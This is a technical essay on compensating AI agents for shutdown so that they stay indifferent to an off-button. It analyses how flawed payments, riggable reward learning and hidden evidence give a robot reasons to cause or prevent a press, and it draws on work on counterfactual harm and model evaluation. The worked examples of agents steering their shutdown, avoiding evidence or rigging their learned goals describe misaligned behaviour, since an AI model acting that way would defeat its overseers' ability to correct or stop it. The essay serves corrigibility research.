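Suppose the robot is learning whether to shut down carefully or carelessly, and a small change in a parameter raises the probability of a careful shutdown by g and lowers that of a careless one by g. With a baseline b, the average update is

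g × (10 − b) − g × (2 − b) = 8g.

The baseline cancels, so the robot learns to be careful whatever b is. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) gives the general proof. The action probabilities add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and a baseline that is the same for every action contributes nothing on average. But a baseline that depends on the action can bias the update. If b is 10 after a careful shutdown and 2 after a careless one, both differences are 0 and the robot learns nothing.

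Some methods use an action-dependent baseline safely. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the algorithm can add a correction term for the baseline's average effect, but has to calculate the term exactly or estimate it with little noise. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) considers actions with several components and lets the baseline for one component depend on the others. The second approach doesn't work for the compensation, because the compensation is a single payment for the whole shutdown. If parking and warning the customer both earn U_S, and the actuary subtracts whatever the robot earned for the warning, the robot has no reason to warn the customer.

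A baseline can also use hindsight. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues developed algorithms that start from an outcome and estimate how relevant an earlier action was to it. Later methods, reviewed in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), evaluate an action given some other fact about the future, such as whether the day turns out to be rainy.

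*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) proves that such a baseline introduces no bias if the later information is independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. In the paper's example, Alice plays badly in a soccer match, but her team wins because of a strong teammate, Megan. With an ordinary baseline, Alice's mistakes get credit for the victory. If the baseline includes Megan's skill, they get almost none, since a team with Megan would probably have won anyway. Including Megan's skill introduces no bias because Alice's play had no effect on it.

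Mesnard and colleagues also tested what happens when information about the action leaks into the baseline. Their agent saw a number and had to match it. It got a higher reward the closer it came, with random noise added, and then received feedback that depended on the number, the action and the noise. An agent that uses all the feedback in its baseline can attribute every reward to luck, so it learns nothing, which they call "learned helplessness". Their method trains the baseline to contain no information about the action. When they weakened that part of the training, performance fell sharply.

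Unlike a baseline, a compensation adds to the agent's utility, so it has to be right on average as well as independent of the agent's behaviour after the press. Otherwise the agent has a reason to cause or prevent the press. A baseline affects only the learning, so the robot learns the same thing on average whether the baseline is 0 or 100.

### Choosing with knowledge of the noise

The actuary can also make a mistake in calculating N₀. Suppose a parcel worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the robot has time to open only one, so continuing is worth 5. After a press, the actuary finds out where the parcel was and sets the bonus to the most the robot could have earned, which is always 10. The penalty cancels the shutdown utility, so a press is worth 5 more than continuing, and the robot tries to get the button pressed. If the operator presses half the time, the robot's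 expected utility is 7.5. Raising the probability of a press to 0.9 increases this to 9.5, so the robot would sacrifice up to 2 units of utility to make that change.

This mistake never makes the bonus too small. Write N(a, u) for the normal utility of a policy *a* when the noise is u. For each u, the best choice in hindsight earns at least as much as any particular policy. This is still true after averaging over u, so

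E[max over *a* of N(a, u)] ≥ max over *a* of E[N(a, u)].

The mean of a maximum is at least the maximum of the means. The two are equal if a single policy is best whatever the noise. Otherwise, the difference is the value to the robot of knowing the noise before it chooses, so it is large in jobs that involve a lot of guessing. For example, with ten doors, continuing is worth 1 and the bonus is still 10. The mistake also affects which jobs the robot takes. If the probability of a press is p, the robot values the job with two doors at 5 + 5p, so it prefers that job to a guaranteed 7 whenever p is above 0.4.

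Planning researchers use the same calculation deliberately. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) describes determinization in hindsight, which treats all future random events as known, finds the best plan for them, and estimates its utility. The result is an upper bound on what a real agent can achieve, because a real agent learns about each event only as it happens. *DESPOT* (2016), which presents an algorithm for planning with incomplete observations, uses bounds of this kind, including a simpler one that assumes the agent can see the full state. A planner can use an overestimate as an upper bound, but a compensation that is too high gives the agent a reason to seek the press.

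The actuary can correct the mistake by choosing the robot's policy before looking at the noise, then replaying the trip and showing the policy only what the robot would have observed. A policy of opening the left door earns 10 or 0, for an average of 5. The actuary may still choose the best policy, as long as the choice doesn't use the inferred noise. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula does this, since its bonus is the highest average any policy can achieve from the history at the moment of the change.

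Buesing and colleagues make a similar distinction in their method for training agents. They suggest that a planner with full knowledge of the starting state could solve simulated tasks, and that its solutions would help train another policy. But when they estimate how well a policy performs, the policy has to act on its own incomplete observations.

### Avoiding evidence when the model is wrong

The third mistake is to use the wrong probabilities for the noise. Suppose a hidden coin determines whether continuing would have been worth 10 or 0. The coin is fair, but the actuary's model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the side worth 10. If the robot doesn't look at the coin, the bonus is 7. If it looks and the result is recorded, the bonus is 10 or 0 with equal probability, averaging 5. A robot that knows the coin is fair would therefore sacrifice up to 2 units of U_S to avoid looking. If the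 model's probability were 0.3, looking would raise the average bonus from 3 to 5, and the robot would sacrifice up to 2 units to look.

The robot can raise its average bonus by choosing what to observe, even if the model gets the average right. Suppose there are two fair coins, each worth 10 or 0, and the model gives their valuable sides probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Without further evidence, the bonus is 7 + 3 = 10, which is correct. If the robot looks at only the second coin, the average bonus rises to 7 + 5 = 12, because this removes the error that lowered the bonus and leaves the one that raised it. The robot then also has a reason to cause a press.

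More data usually corrects a faulty model, and experiments by Buesing and colleagues show how much it can help. In their puzzle, an agent has to push three boxes onto targets in a 10 × 10 grid, but each observation shows most of the tiles as empty. They gave their model the true rules and had it learn which starting positions were likely. When the model generated starting positions from scratch, many were unsolvable, and its estimates of how well three policies would perform were far off. The estimates were accurate when it instead inferred the starting positions from full records of 50 steps each.

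However, those records came from a policy that acted at random and had nothing to gain from the estimates. After a press, the agent's payment depends on the evidence, and the agent may also decide which evidence to collect. Buesing and colleagues add that poor inference can lead us to blame the agent's actions for an outcome that the environment caused, which makes the alternatives look too good. In the robot's case, an actuary who blames the press for a low score that blocked roads caused will pay too much.

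An agent that learns its values can avoid evidence for a similar reason. In an example of Armstrong's, an agent gives equal weight to baking cakes and causing deaths, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It could ask which is right, and has already worked out that the answer would be cake. If it asks, it will bake a cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, so it causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and it therefore chooses not to ask. Armstrong's remedy is to require that, given any fact, the expected future probability of each set of values equals its present probability, whatever the agent does. This agent breaks the rule because it can predict the answer but doesn't act on the prediction until someone tells it the answer.

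There are several ways to stop the robot from steering its payment through the evidence. This table compares two of them with the original rule, for one fair coin and a model probability of 0.7:

| How the actuary treats the coin | Average bonus if the robot looks | Average bonus if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the result if the robot recorded it | 5 | 7 |
| Ignores all evidence from after the press | 7 | 7 |
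| Always checks the coin independently | 5 | 5 |

Ignoring the later evidence removes the reason to avoid the coin, but it makes a press worth 2 more than continuing. An independent check removes both incentives, but it only works if someone can check the coin in every case.

Another repair is to calculate the payment with the agent's own probabilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend this whenever the agent's model of the environment differs from the truth. A robot that also believes the probability is 0.7 expects a bonus of 7 whether or not it looks, and it expects to earn 7 by continuing, so it has nothing to gain by interfering. For an agent that plans, the incentive depends on how far the actuary's model differs from the agent's beliefs. An agent that learns by trial and error instead responds to the payments it receives. If it receives an average of 7 on trips when it doesn't look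 and 5 on trips when it does, it will learn not to look. Mesnard and colleagues need a similar condition for their hindsight baselines. When they infer the noise from a whole trajectory, including the action, their proof requires a perfect model and exact inference.

### Payments that reveal the noise

The fourth mistake is to show the agent its payment while it still has decisions to make. Suppose the hidden coin also determines which of two parking bays is free. After a press, the robot earns a U_S of 4 if it chooses the free bay and 0 otherwise. It can't see the coin, so it expects 2. The actuary subtracts this 2 from what continuing would have been worth, so the payment is 8 if that value was 10 and −2 if it was 0.

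If the robot sees this payment before it parks, it can tell which bay is free and earns 4. Its average total is 4 + 5 − 2 = 7, compared with 5 for continuing, so it has a reason to cause a press. Such leaks never make the press less attractive. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in one of their proofs that extra information cannot hurt an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, because the agent could always ignore the information.

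The simplest repair is to delay the payment until the robot has parked. If that isn't possible, the actuary can subtract the 4 that the robot will earn once it has seen the payment, instead of 2. The payments are then 6 and −4, and the average total is 5 again. The actuary can also set the payment to 5 − 2 = 3 at the press, which reveals nothing about the coin. But even a payment set at the press can reveal information if the actuary bases it on something the robot doesn't know, such as the operator's private notes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction depends only on the history the agent has already seen, so the agent could calculate it itself.

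Hudson gives the agent its reward after it selects an action but before it carries the action out. The reward is a prediction, so neither later evidence nor anything the agent does afterwards can change it. In a neural network, the prediction can come from a critic, a part of the model with access to the same information as the part that chooses actions. The agent therefore learns little from the reward that it couldn't already work out, and the reward reflects its own beliefs. But the designers can't use later evidence to correct a bad prediction. Hudson notes that a critic trained for accuracy may steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict, and proposes making two critics compete so that neither gains by doing this.

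### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it, and define two properties that protect the learning process from the agent. The process is unriggable if no policy changes the expected reward function, whatever has happened so far. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, and the agent's observations only help it find out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse is false.

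The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the child hears "banker" half the time from either parent. But when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

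An agent can exploit an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's reward function normally favours its own side. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead. With or without this switch, the goal is white's victory half the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

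Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on the parents example in a small grid, where each step cost 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. Its expected reward was 5.2, but it earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard. In another version, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent avoided them both, so its reward function remained an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards, and it went directly to the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by that mixture and −0.1 by the correct reward function.

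They also show that any such process becomes uninfluenceable if it uses the answer the agent would have got under a default policy, as the policy counterfactual does. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. In the version where both parents would have said "doctor", an agent trained this way went straight for the doctor's reward and earned 0.9.

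N₀ is uninfluenceable after the press if the actuary uses a fixed policy and the right noise model, because the noise alone then determines N₀. The penalty is riggable if the actuary subtracts the U_S the robot actually earned, because the robot can raise its expected payment by shutting down carelessly. Whether a payment is riggable also depends on the agent's beliefs, because the definition uses expectations. A bonus based on a probability of 0.7 is unriggable for a robot that shares this estimate, but riggable for one that knows the coin is fair.

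Making a payment unriggable is enough to remove a risk-neutral agent's incentive to steer it. The agent adds the payment to its other utility, so only the expected payment matters to it. The chess agent's reward function instead determines what it should do, so the agent gains by arranging to have the easier goal.

Even an uninfluenceable payment can give the agent a reason to cause the press. In the example with two doors, the bonus is 10 whatever the robot does afterwards, but continuing is worth only 5. In the parking example, the payment depends only on the coin, but the robot can use the payment to work out which bay is free. To remove these incentives, the designers have to make the whole pressed branch, including anything the agent learns from the payment, worth the same on average as the unpressed one.

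## Risk attitudes, capped payments and guarantees for each trajectory

Equal averages are enough for an agent that cares only about expected utility. An agent that also cares about risk needs a closer match, as do designers who want to guarantee something about each individual case. The compensation can make the pressed branch match the unpressed one in three ways, each stricter than the last. N₀ is again the normal utility a case would yield without a press.

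| What matches | Condition on the total after a press | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| The mean | Its average equals the average of N₀ in the pressed cases | A mean |
| The distribution | It takes each value as often as N₀ does in the pressed cases | A distribution |
| Every noise outcome | It equals N₀ in each single case | The pairing of pressed and unpressed outcomes |

As before, trials with a disconnected button supply the mean and the distribution, but the pairing has to come from the causal mechanism.

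### Agents that care about risk

Suppose shutting down yields 0 for certain, and continuing yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. The compensation is then 5. If the agent maximises the expected square root of its total, the press is worth √5 (about 2.24) and continuing is worth 0.5 × √10 (about 1.58), so it tries to get the button pressed. If it maximises the expected square, the press is worth 25 and continuing is worth 50, so it tries to prevent the press.

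Lowering the payment to 2.5 would make the square-root agent indifferent, but an agent with another attitude to risk would need another amount. A random payment makes agents indifferent whatever their attitude to risk. After a press, the designers toss a coin and pay 0 or 10, so the pressed branch offers the same gamble as continuing. They don't need to know what continuing would have earned in this particular case, and they will sometimes pay 10 when it would have earned nothing.

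If the press depends on the circumstances, the designers have to draw the payment from the distribution for the pressed cases. The delivery robot's pressed trips would have scored 15 with probability 0.2 and 5 with probability 0.8. When the total after a press follows this distribution, the probability that the agent ends up with any amount x is

P(no press, N₀ = x) + P(press) × P(N₀ = x | press) = P(N₀ = x).

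The agent then ranks its first actions as if there were no button, whatever its attitude to risk.

The utility of shutting down may also depend on chance. Suppose continuing yields 10 or 20, and shutting down yields 2 in bad weather and 6 in good weather. If the designers set the compensation by drawing 10 or 20 and subtracting the average shutdown utility of 4, the robot's total utility after shutdown is 8, 12, 18 or 22, a wider spread than continuing offers. Subtracting the actual shutdown utility instead, 2 in bad weather and 6 in good weather, brings the total back to 10 or 20. The deduction can safely depend on the weather because the robot doesn't control it.

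For a risk-averse agent, a per-trajectory payment can create an incentive to avoid information. In the earlier example of a hidden fair coin, the agent receives 10 or 0 if it looks and 5 if it doesn't. An agent with square-root utility values looking at 1.58 and not looking at 2.24, so it would give up as much as 2.5 units to prevent the result from being recorded. Designers can remove this incentive by drawing one noise setting from the probabilities they infer after the press and paying N₀ for that setting, instead of paying the average. The payment is then 10 or 0 with equal probability whether or not the agent looks.

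An agent that dislikes extra stages of uncertainty could still treat the branches differently, because a random payment can add a stage that continuing doesn't have. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) describes a gambler who deducts 10% from the value of a lottery for each stage of uncertainty. If $100 is worth 1, a 60% chance of it is worth 0.54 when one draw decides, but 0.531 when the same overall chance is spread over two draws.

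### Risk aversion inside the utility function

A common reply is that risk aversion belongs inside the utility function, as Carey and Everitt assume, so the problem shouldn't arise. In the example, the designers would define U_N as the square root of the score. Continuing is then worth 0 or 3.16, with an average of 1.58, so they add a compensation of 1.58 on the same scale. The agent is risk-neutral in these units, so equal means are enough to make it indifferent.

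A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supports the reply. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) reviews its four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never form a cycle, mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't reverse a preference, and neither do small enough changes in probability. Any agent that satisfies these axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function, so there is always a scale on which equal means are enough for indifference.

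The designers still have to know that scale, and for some agents it doesn't exist. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Koch and colleagues discuss, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the second implies that it is less. The reply therefore works for the formal model, where the programmers write the utility function. If nobody knows a trained agent's attitude to risk, a random payment is safer.

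### Payments that never fall below zero

Designers might also want a compensation that is never negative. The pairing can then matter even to a risk-neutral agent. Suppose U_N and U_S are each 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the agent has no choices left after a press, so subtracting the U_S it earned can't affect its behaviour. The payment is U_N − U_S, or 0 if that difference is negative.

| Noise in the two branches | Average of U_N − U_S | Average of the capped payment |
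|---|---|---|
| Matched: both are 10 or both are 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 2.5 |
| Opposed: one is 10 when the other is 0 | 0 | 5 |

Without a payment, both branches are worth 5, so the agent's gain from a press equals the average capped payment. The uncapped difference averages 0 because its positive and negative values cancel. The cap removes the negative values, so the average payment depends on how often U_N is 10 and U_S is 0 together.

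Let k be the probability of that coincidence, so that the average payment is 10k. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, the probability that two events both occur is at most the smaller of their probabilities, and at least their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. Each of the two events here has probability one half, so k can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and the agent's gain lies between 0 and 5. Experiments can't narrow this range, because whatever k is, U_N is 10 half the time in trials without a press, and U_S is 10 half the time in trials with one.

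The agent's average gain from a press depends on the mechanism the designers choose for calculating the payment. They pay nothing after a U_S of 10. After a U_S of 0 they pay 10r, where r is the probability, in their model, that continuing would have earned 10. The agent therefore gains 5r on average from a press. The value of r is 0 in a model with matched noise, 0.5 with independent noise and 1 with opposed noise. All three models fit the data equally well. But if r is 1, an agent that can raise the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 would give up as much as 0.4 × 5 = 2 units to do it.

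Capping the difference of the means avoids the dependence on the pairing. The payment is the larger of 0 and E[U_N] − E[U_S], which the designers can calculate from trials of each branch. The payment here is 0. The cap can still distort the agent's incentives. If U_S averaged 8, the correct compensation would be −3, and a payment of 0 would make the press worth 3 more than continuing, though the designers would know the size of this distortion.

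They could also avoid negative payments without a cap by adding 10 to the agent's utility whether or not the button is pressed. The payment after a press would then range from 0 to 20 on top of the shutdown utility, and the average utility would be 15 in both branches. A cap would change nothing for the delivery robot, because continuing always yields at least 5 and shutting down at most 3.

A theorem in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows exactly which payments have this problem. It covers losses that depend on the outcomes of all the options, including those nobody chose. The expected loss can be calculated from the separate distributions, whatever these are, only if the loss is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each depend on one option's outcome. U_N − U_S is additive, but the capped payment isn't.

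With two possible values, a payment is additive if its sum over the two opposed pairs equals its sum over the two matched pairs. The sums are equal for the uncapped difference (10 − 10 = 0 and 0 + 0 = 0) but not for the capped payment (10 + 0 = 10 and 0 + 0 = 0). Koch and Imai also show that every loss is additive if there are only two outcomes and one option never does worse than the other. In the example, that assumption would force U_N and U_S to be 10 in the same cases, so the agent would gain nothing.

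### Ranking language models

Rankings of language models can depend on the pairing too. A language model produces text by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, at random from a list of probabilities. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares models that draw with the same random numbers to models that draw independently. The difference between two models' average scores is the same either way, although it can be estimated from fewer samples when the models share random numbers. But many evaluations use a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. The win rate is an average over pairs of answers and isn't additive, so it can change with how the answers are paired.

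Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and two models give the good answer with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5. With independent draws, the weaker model wins 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the comparisons and the stronger one wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With shared draws, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 10%. (This assumes a common type of sampler, which never switches to a different answer when the probability of the one it drew goes up.) The stronger model leads by 10 percentage points in both cases, so the method doesn't affect a contest between two models.

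With three models it can. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

| Model | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Average win rate, independent draws | Average win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 15.675% | 2.25% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.225% | 3% |

Model A comes last with independent draws and first with shared ones. These win rates are exact, so more samples wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Averaged over the two prompts, A gives the good answer 70% of the time, C 69.5% and B 69%, so in this example the ranking with shared draws agrees with the average scores.

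The effect was smaller in their experiment. Six Llama models answered each of 500 questions from a public chatbot site ten times, and GPT-4o judged the answers in pairs. With independent random draws, the 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared draws, the original model ranked first alone, at 36.7% to 35.6%, and the other four models kept their places. The top two models also tied 24% more often in direct comparisons with shared draws.

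### Choosing whom to help

Objectives that penalise inequality also depend on more than averages. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, consider a school with four students and enough money to tutor two of them. Tutoring raises any student's test score by 1. The school has recorded one background trait, which two of the students have and two lack. In each pair, one student scored 1 and the other 2.

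The school could tutor the two students without the trait, and the four scores would then be 2, 3, 1 and 2. Or it could infer each student's personal noise from the earlier score and tutor the two who scored 1, so that everyone scores 2. The average is 2 either way. Bynum and colleagues use a measure of welfare that equals the expected lower score of two students drawn at random, with replacement. It is 26/16 if the school chooses by trait and 32/16 if it tutors the two low scorers.

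The advantage of tutoring last year's low scorers depends on the noise staying the same from year to year. In the example, the noise adds 0, 1 or 2 to a score with equal probability. If the noise were redrawn before the next test, last year's low scorers would no longer be the ones who needed help. The same measure, applied to the new distribution of scores, gives 1.56 for choosing by trait and 1.40 for tutoring last year's low scorers, so choosing by trait becomes the better option.

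Bynum and colleagues also simulated 1,000 units with varying amounts of stable and changing noise. Keeping each unit's noise gave exact predictions when the noise was stable, and better predictions than redrawing it when units differed greatly from each other. Redrawing sometimes gave better predictions when the units were alike and their noise changed over time.

### A guarantee for every case

Designers might want to guarantee that a press leaves no case worse off. In the example where shutting down yields 0 and continuing yields 0 or 10, a fixed payment of 5 falls short by 5 in half the cases, and a random payment of 0 or 10 falls short by 10 in a quarter of them. The average shortfall is 2.5 under both. Only a payment equal to N₀ removes the shortfall without overpaying, and making that payment requires the right mechanism and a record that reveals the relevant noise. Without these, designers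 can keep the guarantee only by always paying 10, which makes a press worth 5 more than continuing.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define the harm of an action as the amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, or 0 if the person would have been worse off. If the default is to leave the button alone, the harm of an uncompensated press equals the capped payment.

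Benefit is defined in the same way as harm, but with the two outcomes exchanged. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility. In the capped example, a press causes equal average harm and benefit (0, 2.5 or 5 of each, depending on the pairing), so the difference is always 0. The agent gains from a press because the capped payment makes up for the harm but lets the agent keep the benefit.

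Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the first never harms anyone, whereas 10% of all patients die from the second but would have lived without it. A trial comparing either treatment with no treatment would show recovery rates of 80% and 50%. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, these rates are consistent with any level of harm from 0 to 20%, so doctors need to know how the treatments work to tell them apart.

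Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should subtract a multiple of the expected harm from its expected utility. They call harm needless if another action would have caused less harm with no loss of expected utility. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome will lead to needless harm after some change in the distribution of outcomes.

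They applied the idea to the drug aripiprazole, using a model, fitted to randomised trials, of how symptoms respond to the dose. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm penalty of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. These harm figures depend on the model's assumption about how one patient's responses to different doses are related, which the trials can't confirm.

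Such a penalty would give an agent a new reason to prevent its button from being pressed. With the fixed payment of 5, a press has an expected harm of 2.5, so an agent that subtracts this harm once values the press at 2.5 and continuing at 5.

### Objections to counterfactual harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that the default action can never be harmful under this definition. A doctor who follows the clinical guidelines harms the patient if the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction, but this does not count as harm if following the guidelines is the default. They also consider a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack made him no worse off than he would have been without it, yet it seems to have harmed him.

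Richens and colleagues have a second definition for such cases, which counts only effects along chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues reply that it gives the modeller too much freedom to choose the paths. Their own definition compares the outcome with a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues answer that this definition attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute in large models. Little of this dispute affects the compensation, which doesn't assign blame. If the robot would have broken down a moment after the press, continuing was worth little, so a small bonus is correct.

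Gelman and Mikhaeil raise a problem that does concern incentives. A player of Russian roulette can keep a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by it. If the two guns are independent, switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills the player with probability 5/42. The value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

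This result depends on the pairing. If k is the probability that switching kills the player, the probability that it saves the player must be k + 1/42, and the value of switching is 1/84 − 0.5k, so switching is better only if k is below 1/42. Gelman and Mikhaeil recommend averaging over each gun's chances and then weighting the difference, which gives 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84. This is the same fix as capping the difference of the means. They would keep the pairing where it reflects lasting differences between people, such as genetic conditions that make different antidotes fail.

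Koch and colleagues defend the original rule. They apply the same numbers to a judge's choice between releasing an arrested person and demanding bail. Bail slightly reduces the overall rate of rearrest, but it also causes some rearrests that release would have avoided, and a judge might reasonably give those more weight. They also show that averaging first doesn't always give the same answer. The rule can be written as 0.5 × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁), where y₀ and y₁ are 1 if the player survives with the old and the new gun. Putting the survival probabilities into this formula gives −1/21 again.

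A rule based on harm can also produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis, with these outcomes from worst to best:

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1/6 | | |
| Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | | 1/2 | |
| Multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis | | | 5/6 |
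| Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | | |
| Cure with side effects | | 1/2 | |
| Cure without side effects | | | 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half the patients, because half are cured and nobody does that well untreated. They may also help patients who would have died untreated but survive with resistant tuberculosis. At most 1/6 of patients are in that group, so strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients too. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches to an option that helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

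The rule in this example ignores the size of each gain or loss, and its baseline changes with every comparison. Richens and colleagues' measure counts the size, and with one fixed default it gives each option a single number, so it can't produce a circle. Koch and colleagues reply more generally that preferences over the complete set of potential outcomes, including those of options nobody chose, can satisfy all four axioms. Circles appear only when we translate these preferences into a ranking of actual outcomes and let it depend on which options are available.

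Analysts can sometimes detect harm without counterfactual reasoning. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reconsider an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which a treatment reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points but kills 21% of the men, all of whom would have lived without it. The average effect does not show this harm, but it becomes visible when the analyst separates the men by the treatment they would have chosen, much as a trial with a disconnected button separates trips by whether the operator tried to press it. The treatment reduces deaths by 70 percentage points among men who would have chosen it and raises them by 70 points among the others.

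Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, when each patient either lives or dies, the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether the data show any harm. But the data determine the exact amount of harm only in unusual cases, such as this one, where every man who would have refused the treatment dies if he gets it. A capped payment depends on that amount, so it usually needs an assumption about the pairing.

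## Shared noise as variance reduction and the choice of causal mechanism

For a risk-neutral agent and an uncapped payment, the pairing of pressed and unpressed outcomes doesn't affect the correct compensation, but it does affect how many simulated runs the designers need to estimate it. Suppose they simulate the agent up to a press and then continue each run in two branches. In the pressed branch, a fixed reference policy shuts the agent down and earns S. In the unpressed branch, the agent carries on and earns N. The compensation is the average of N − S. The designers can use the same random numbers in both branches or draw them separately.

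### The variance of a difference

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. With n independent pairs of runs, the estimated average of N − S has the variance

(σ_N² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Nσ_S) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between N and S within a pair, a number from −1 to 1. The formula follows from a short calculation. The distance of N − S from its mean is N's distance from its own mean minus S's distance from its own mean. Squaring this gives two squares, which average σ_N² and σ_S², minus twice a product, which averages ρσ_Nσ_S. This last quantity is the covariance. Averaging over n independent pairs then divides everything by n.

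If the branches use separate random numbers, ρ is 0. Suppose both standard deviations are 10. The numerator is 200 with separate numbers, but only 20 if sharing numbers raises ρ to 0.9. To get an estimate with a standard error of 0.1, the designers need 20,000 pairs with separate numbers or 2,000 with shared numbers. A negative correlation is worse than none, since the numerator rises to 380 if ρ is −0.9.

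Sharing noise helps much less when a shutdown has nearly the same value every time. If σ_S is 1 and σ_N is still 10, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the numerator only from 101 to 83, and even a perfect correlation leaves 81. The designers would do better to simulate more unpressed runs than pressed ones. With 2,200 runs, 1,100 shared pairs give a variance of 83/1,100, or about 0.075. Simulating 2,000 unpressed runs and 200 pressed ones without sharing gives a variance of 100/2,000 + 1/200 = 0.055.

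Sharing the noise also can't correct an error in its distribution. On the delivery robot's pressed trips, using the same roads in both branches lowers the variance from 16.64 to 10.24 and leaves the mean at 5.6. A designer who forgot that most of these trips have blocked roads would get a mean of 8 with or without sharing.

Shared noise can reduce the number of samples even more when an agent compares two first actions. With the right compensation, the agent ranks these actions by the normal utility it would get without a press. Suppose dodging the operator lowers the robot's score by 1 on any roads, from 15 to 14 or from 5 to 4. With separate roads, the difference between working and dodging has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50, so the agent needs 5,000 pairs for a standard error of 0.1. With shared roads, the difference is 1 in every pair, so one pair is enough.

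Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how many samples shared random numbers save when comparing language models. They gave two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions on college computer science and estimated the difference between their average scores. With shared random numbers, they needed 40% fewer samples to reduce the error to about 0.034. For more similar models, the saving reached 75%. Similar models tend to answer the same questions correctly when they draw the same random numbers, so their scores have a positive covariance. For very different models, the covariance was close to zero and sharing random numbers made almost no difference.

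*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives the same condition for simulations in which the agents learn. In these simulations, a seed determines an entire training run instead of a single random draw, but the reduction in variance still depends on the covariance between the two outcomes.

### Giving the same event the same random number

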